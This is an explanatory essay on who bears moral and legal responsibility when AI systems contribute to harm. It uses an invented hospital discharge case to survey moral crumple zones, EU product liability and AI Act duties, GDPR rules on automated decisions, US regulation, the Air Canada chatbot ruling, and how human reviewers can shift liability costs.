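They could still have predicted roughly how often it would happen. A tester who finds that the summariser omits a blood thinner for 1 patient in 100 doesn't know which patient will be next, but she knows enough to share responsibility for releasing it. Similarly, a drug company can't predict which patient will have a rare reaction, but people expect it to measure the rate and warn doctors. Matthias's argument is therefore strongest for failures that nobody foresaw and that reasonable testing would have missed, and a company that did no testing can't use its ignorance as an excuse.

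A more common difficulty may be that many people each contributed a little to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible. In a case like the strike on the school in Minab, several people may be at fault, even if outsiders cannot identify them.

### The moral crumple zone

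Matthias worried that nobody would be to blame, whereas Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure she could barely control, and this protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Workers had left another valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also couldn't read the water level in a key tank directly and had to infer it from a second tank. Because the second tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks,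 a newspaper's front-page headline put the blame mainly on "human error". The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but kept the reactor running.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they acted on wrong information, and other people had decided what information the control room would provide. Ms Alder's doctor is in much the same position. Her name is on the discharge note, but nothing on her screen shows that a letter is missing.

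Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. According to prosecutors, she had been watching a television show on her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. Still, Uber had her monitor a car in which she rarely had to intervene, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

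### Assigning responsibility in advance

One reply to Matthias is that institutions can decide in advance who will answer for a system. Employers already pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work, even if the managers did nothing wrong. A hospital could likewise agree to pay for its software's mistakes and name someone who has to explain them. Ms Alder would then get compensation and an explanation, though this wouldn't prove that anyone deserved blame.

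The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models applies this idea inside companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must allocate four responsibilities for large-scale risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without those resources, the person given the job can become a new crumple zone. For example, a hospital's head of clinical AI who cannot see the vendor's test results or switch off the summariser would take the blame for harm they had no power to prevent.

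People may also disagree about who controls a decision. In arbitration, a private alternative to the courts, an institution runs the proceedings but the arbitrators decide the case. In July 2026, sixteen arbitration institutions wrote to the European Commission about its draft guidelines on high-risk AI. They warned that the guidelines could place duties on the wrong parties, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration*.

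### One discharge, four parties

Suppose that Ms Alder's clinic belongs to an Irish hospital, which started using the system in January 2027, and that an investigation establishes these invented facts:

| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its model sometimes drops details from long files | The model, and its warnings to customers |
| Software vendor | In its tests, the search tool could not read 1 scanned letter in 12 | The search tool, and whether the screen warns about unreadable letters |
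| Hospital | The vendor had emailed a warning about scanned letters, which a manager did not pass on | Staff training, the length of appointments, and whether to keep using the system |
| Doctor | The summary, and what Ms Alder told her | Her questions, whether she opened the file, and the discharge itself |

The vendor and the hospital deserve most of the blame. The vendor knew about the exact fault and could have fixed it for every customer at once, and the hospital ignored a warning. The doctor deserves some blame because she had the last chance to prevent the harm, and a doctor should ask a 71-year-old with a head injury about blood thinners. But nobody had told her that the system could miss a letter, and she can do the least to prevent the next such harm.

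The developer's share of the responsibility is small in this case. It would be larger if the developer had advertised the model for summarising medical records, or had changed the model without notice and the new version omitted more medicines.

A hospital's knowledge of the risks also depends on whether the vendor's claims were true. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patient records for hospitals. The company had advertised fewer than one severe hallucination, or invented statement, per 100,000 summaries. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations. The attorney general alleged that the claims were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose more about its accuracy. The settlement concerned advertising, and the attorney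 general did not allege that any patient was harmed.

### What each party may have to pay

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, an injured person can claim compensation from the maker of defective software without proving that anyone was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the Directive treats software as a product even when the vendor supplies it as an online service, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Ms Alder would have to prove that the system was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

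Proving a defect in a language model could be very difficult, so the Directive helps claimants. Once Ms Alder has made a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor does not, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the vendor proves otherwise. According to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*, the same presumption applies if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a vendor that ignores them may therefore find it harder to defend a compensation claim.

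Manufacturers can often avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale. The vendor can't use this defence if the defect came from its own update or its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a product remains under its manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it.

The model developer might also have to pay, because the Directive covers makers of defective components. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now* reports that a business can count as a manufacturer if it substantially changes a product outside the original maker's control, including by reconfiguring it. A hospital that replaced the vendor's model with a cheaper one could therefore count as a manufacturer and might have to pay too.

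The Directive doesn't cover services such as medical care. Ms Alder's claim against the hospital and the doctor would therefore depend on Irish law, and she would generally have to prove negligence. If the hospital employs the doctor, the hospital or its insurer would normally pay. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Ms Alder's lawyers may therefore find it easier to pursue the vendor than the hospital, even though the hospital ignored a warning.

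The Directive also leaves out many of the harms that public agencies cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit, or an asylum seeker like Ms Aziz whose claim an official wrongly refuses, cannot get compensation under it for the error alone.

Some EU countries may miss the deadline for adopting the revised Product Liability Directive. By June 2026 only Hungary had passed the necessary national law, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government expected to meet the deadline. Britain is not bound by the Directive, but its Law Commission proposed similar rules for software in October 2026.

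### The duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm and does not compensate people for it. The fines the EU's AI Office can impose go to the EU budget. The Act gives most duties to the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out both definitions. In Ms Alder's case, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

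For high-risk systems, the provider's main duties include:

- Risk management (Article 9): it must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life.
- Records (Article 12): it must build the system so that it can log events automatically.
- Human oversight (Article 14): it must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively.
- Accuracy (Article 15): the system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the instructions must state.

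The Act does not specify what accuracy is appropriate for a discharge recommendation. Official technical standards were supposed to provide such details. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on how providers manage quality.

The oversight duty is more specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, though the trials with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggest that awareness may not be enough. The Article doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers should catch. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it requires two competent people to confirm each match, but EU or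 national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Deployers must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

A system for one of the uses listed in the annex can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider decides this itself, but must document its reasons and register the system. Data Protection Report notes that the exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people. A program that sorts asylum interviews by date might qualify, but one that assessed Ms Aziz's credibility from her personal characteristics would not. The exemption makes sense for tasks like sorting files but is risky for summaries, as Ms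 Alder's case shows. It applies only to uses listed in the annex, so the maker of a medical device could not use it.

Companies cannot easily avoid the AI Act's duties with a disclaimer. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission proposes treating a general-purpose system as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. The user can also take on a provider's duties. For example, an asylum office that started using an ordinary chatbot to assess claims could become the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for the required testing and paperwork. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

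None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore install a system shortly before the deadline and avoid the duties until its design changed significantly. That may not take long for a system built on a language model, since vendors often replace these models.

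### Automated decisions and data protection

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a decision that significantly affects someone can rely solely on automated processing only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their view and ask for a human to intervene. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the Article to make automated decisions easier to justify under a contract.

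An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each output. The EU's Court of Justice limited that tactic in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a model's rating of Ms Aziz's credibility might count as a decision if officials almost always followed it. Spatola cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, because a person can be formally responsible for a decision while relying too heavily on a machine.

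In 2025 the court also ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that used a readable formula could provide this, but one that used a language model might have only the model's own explanation, which may not match how it produced the result.

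### Rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision support for health professionals if it does not analyse medical images or signals and if professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It now generally does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

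Ms Alder's doctor could not independently review a letter that the summariser never showed the doctor, so the software should probably not qualify for exemption from FDA review. But a vendor has a strong incentive to claim that doctors can check its product. If the FDA accepts that claim, the agency does not review the software because the doctor is expected to.

Federal agencies follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the systems, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The rules do not cover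 national security systems, so they exclude military targeting, as the EU's AI Act also does.

Under Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, a health insurer's medical director must review each case individually and use independent medical judgement before the insurer refuses a claim or treatment as medically unnecessary. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, which would include a language model. The law makes the director answerable for a refusal but sets no minimum time for the review, so an insurer could comply on paper while its director spent a few seconds on each case.

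### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Courts have decided few cases about harm from automated advice. One of the clearest concerned a small airfare refund. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline did not give refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

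Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave a customer, Moffatt. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, noting that it would make the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of its website against another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

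The decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt was a customer rather than a professional with a duty to check. A hospital could reasonably argue that a doctor should know not to trust a summary. But the tribunal's reasoning would help Ms Alder if she had typed her symptoms into the clinic's tablet and its chatbot had told her to go home.

### What the hospital must record

To find out who was at fault, investigators need to reconstruct what happened on the day of the decision. Running the case through the model again may give a different result, especially if someone has since rescanned the cardiologist's letter, so the hospital has to save the details when the decision is made.

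| Record | What it could settle in Ms Alder's case |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the system had changed since the hospital tested it |
| Full prompt, including the vendor's hidden instructions | Whether someone had told the model to keep summaries short |
| Documents retrieved, and any the system could not read | Whether the cardiologist's letter reached the model |
| Exact output | Whether the summary mentioned warfarin |
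| What the doctor saw | Whether a warning appeared on her screen or behind a closed tab |
| What she opened, changed and decided, with times | Whether she checked the file, and whether she first planned a scan |

The third record can show whether the fault lay with the vendor's search tool, which never gave the model the letter, or with the model, which received the letter but left the warfarin out of its summary. The two faults look the same to the doctor.

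The AI Act is less specific. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, logs must capture events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 also requires a record of who verified each result, but it does not generally require one of what a reviewer saw. The privacy association IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* advises organisations to keep evidence of who the named reviewer was, what authority they had, when they were supposed to intervene and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It warns that an organisational chart does not prove any of this.

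The time limits for keeping logs and for bringing claims do not match either. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* explains that deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The final limit is ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could destroy the evidence before Ms Alder's family had found a lawyer. Longer storage has drawbacks too, because the logs contain private medical details and a minute-by-minute record of how staff work.

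Incomplete records could also shift more of the blame for the system's failures onto the doctor. If the hospital logs every click she makes but not which letters the system failed to read, an investigation will find plenty of evidence about her actions and very little about the software.

The person affected also needs access to some of these records. For most of the uses in the AI Act's annex, Article 86 entitles anyone significantly affected by a decision to a clear explanation of its main elements and the system's role in it. That might help Ms Aziz learn that a model had rated her credibility. To contest the rating, she would also need to see which passages of her interview the model had received and what it wrote about them.

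### How a reviewer can move the cost

Adding a reviewer can change who pays for mistakes much more than it changes how many there are. Suppose a vendor's system is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, and one error in ten leads to a claim of €50,000. If the vendor pays every claim, it pays €2.5 million. Now suppose a hurried doctor has to approve each recommendation. She catches 10% of the errors and adds none of her own, so the claims fall to €2.25 million. If the vendor's contract makes the hospital pay four-fifths of that because its doctor had the final say, the vendor pays €450,000, which is 82% less than before, even though harm has fallen by only 10%.

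The vendor also has less reason to improve the system. With the doctor in place, halving the model's errors would save about €1.1 million in claims. If the improvement cost €500,000, it would be worthwhile overall, but the vendor would lose money on it because it would save only €225,000. The hospital could offer to pay for the improvement if it knew about the errors.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a vendor cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, but the vendor and the hospital can still agree on which of them bears the cost in the end.

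Transferring liability to a reviewer is unfair when the reviewer lacked the time or the information to find the error. Spatola calls this kind of oversight "procedural theater". But a radiologist who can examine a scan properly, and approves an obvious mistake without looking, should answer for it. So should the lawyer Steven Schwartz, who could have looked up the cases that ChatGPT invented.

A hospital could write the difference into its contract. The vendor would pay for harm from its system's errors unless it could show from the saved records that the reviewer was shown the missing fact and had enough time to act on it. In Ms Alder's case, the vendor would have to produce a saved screen that showed the warfarin.
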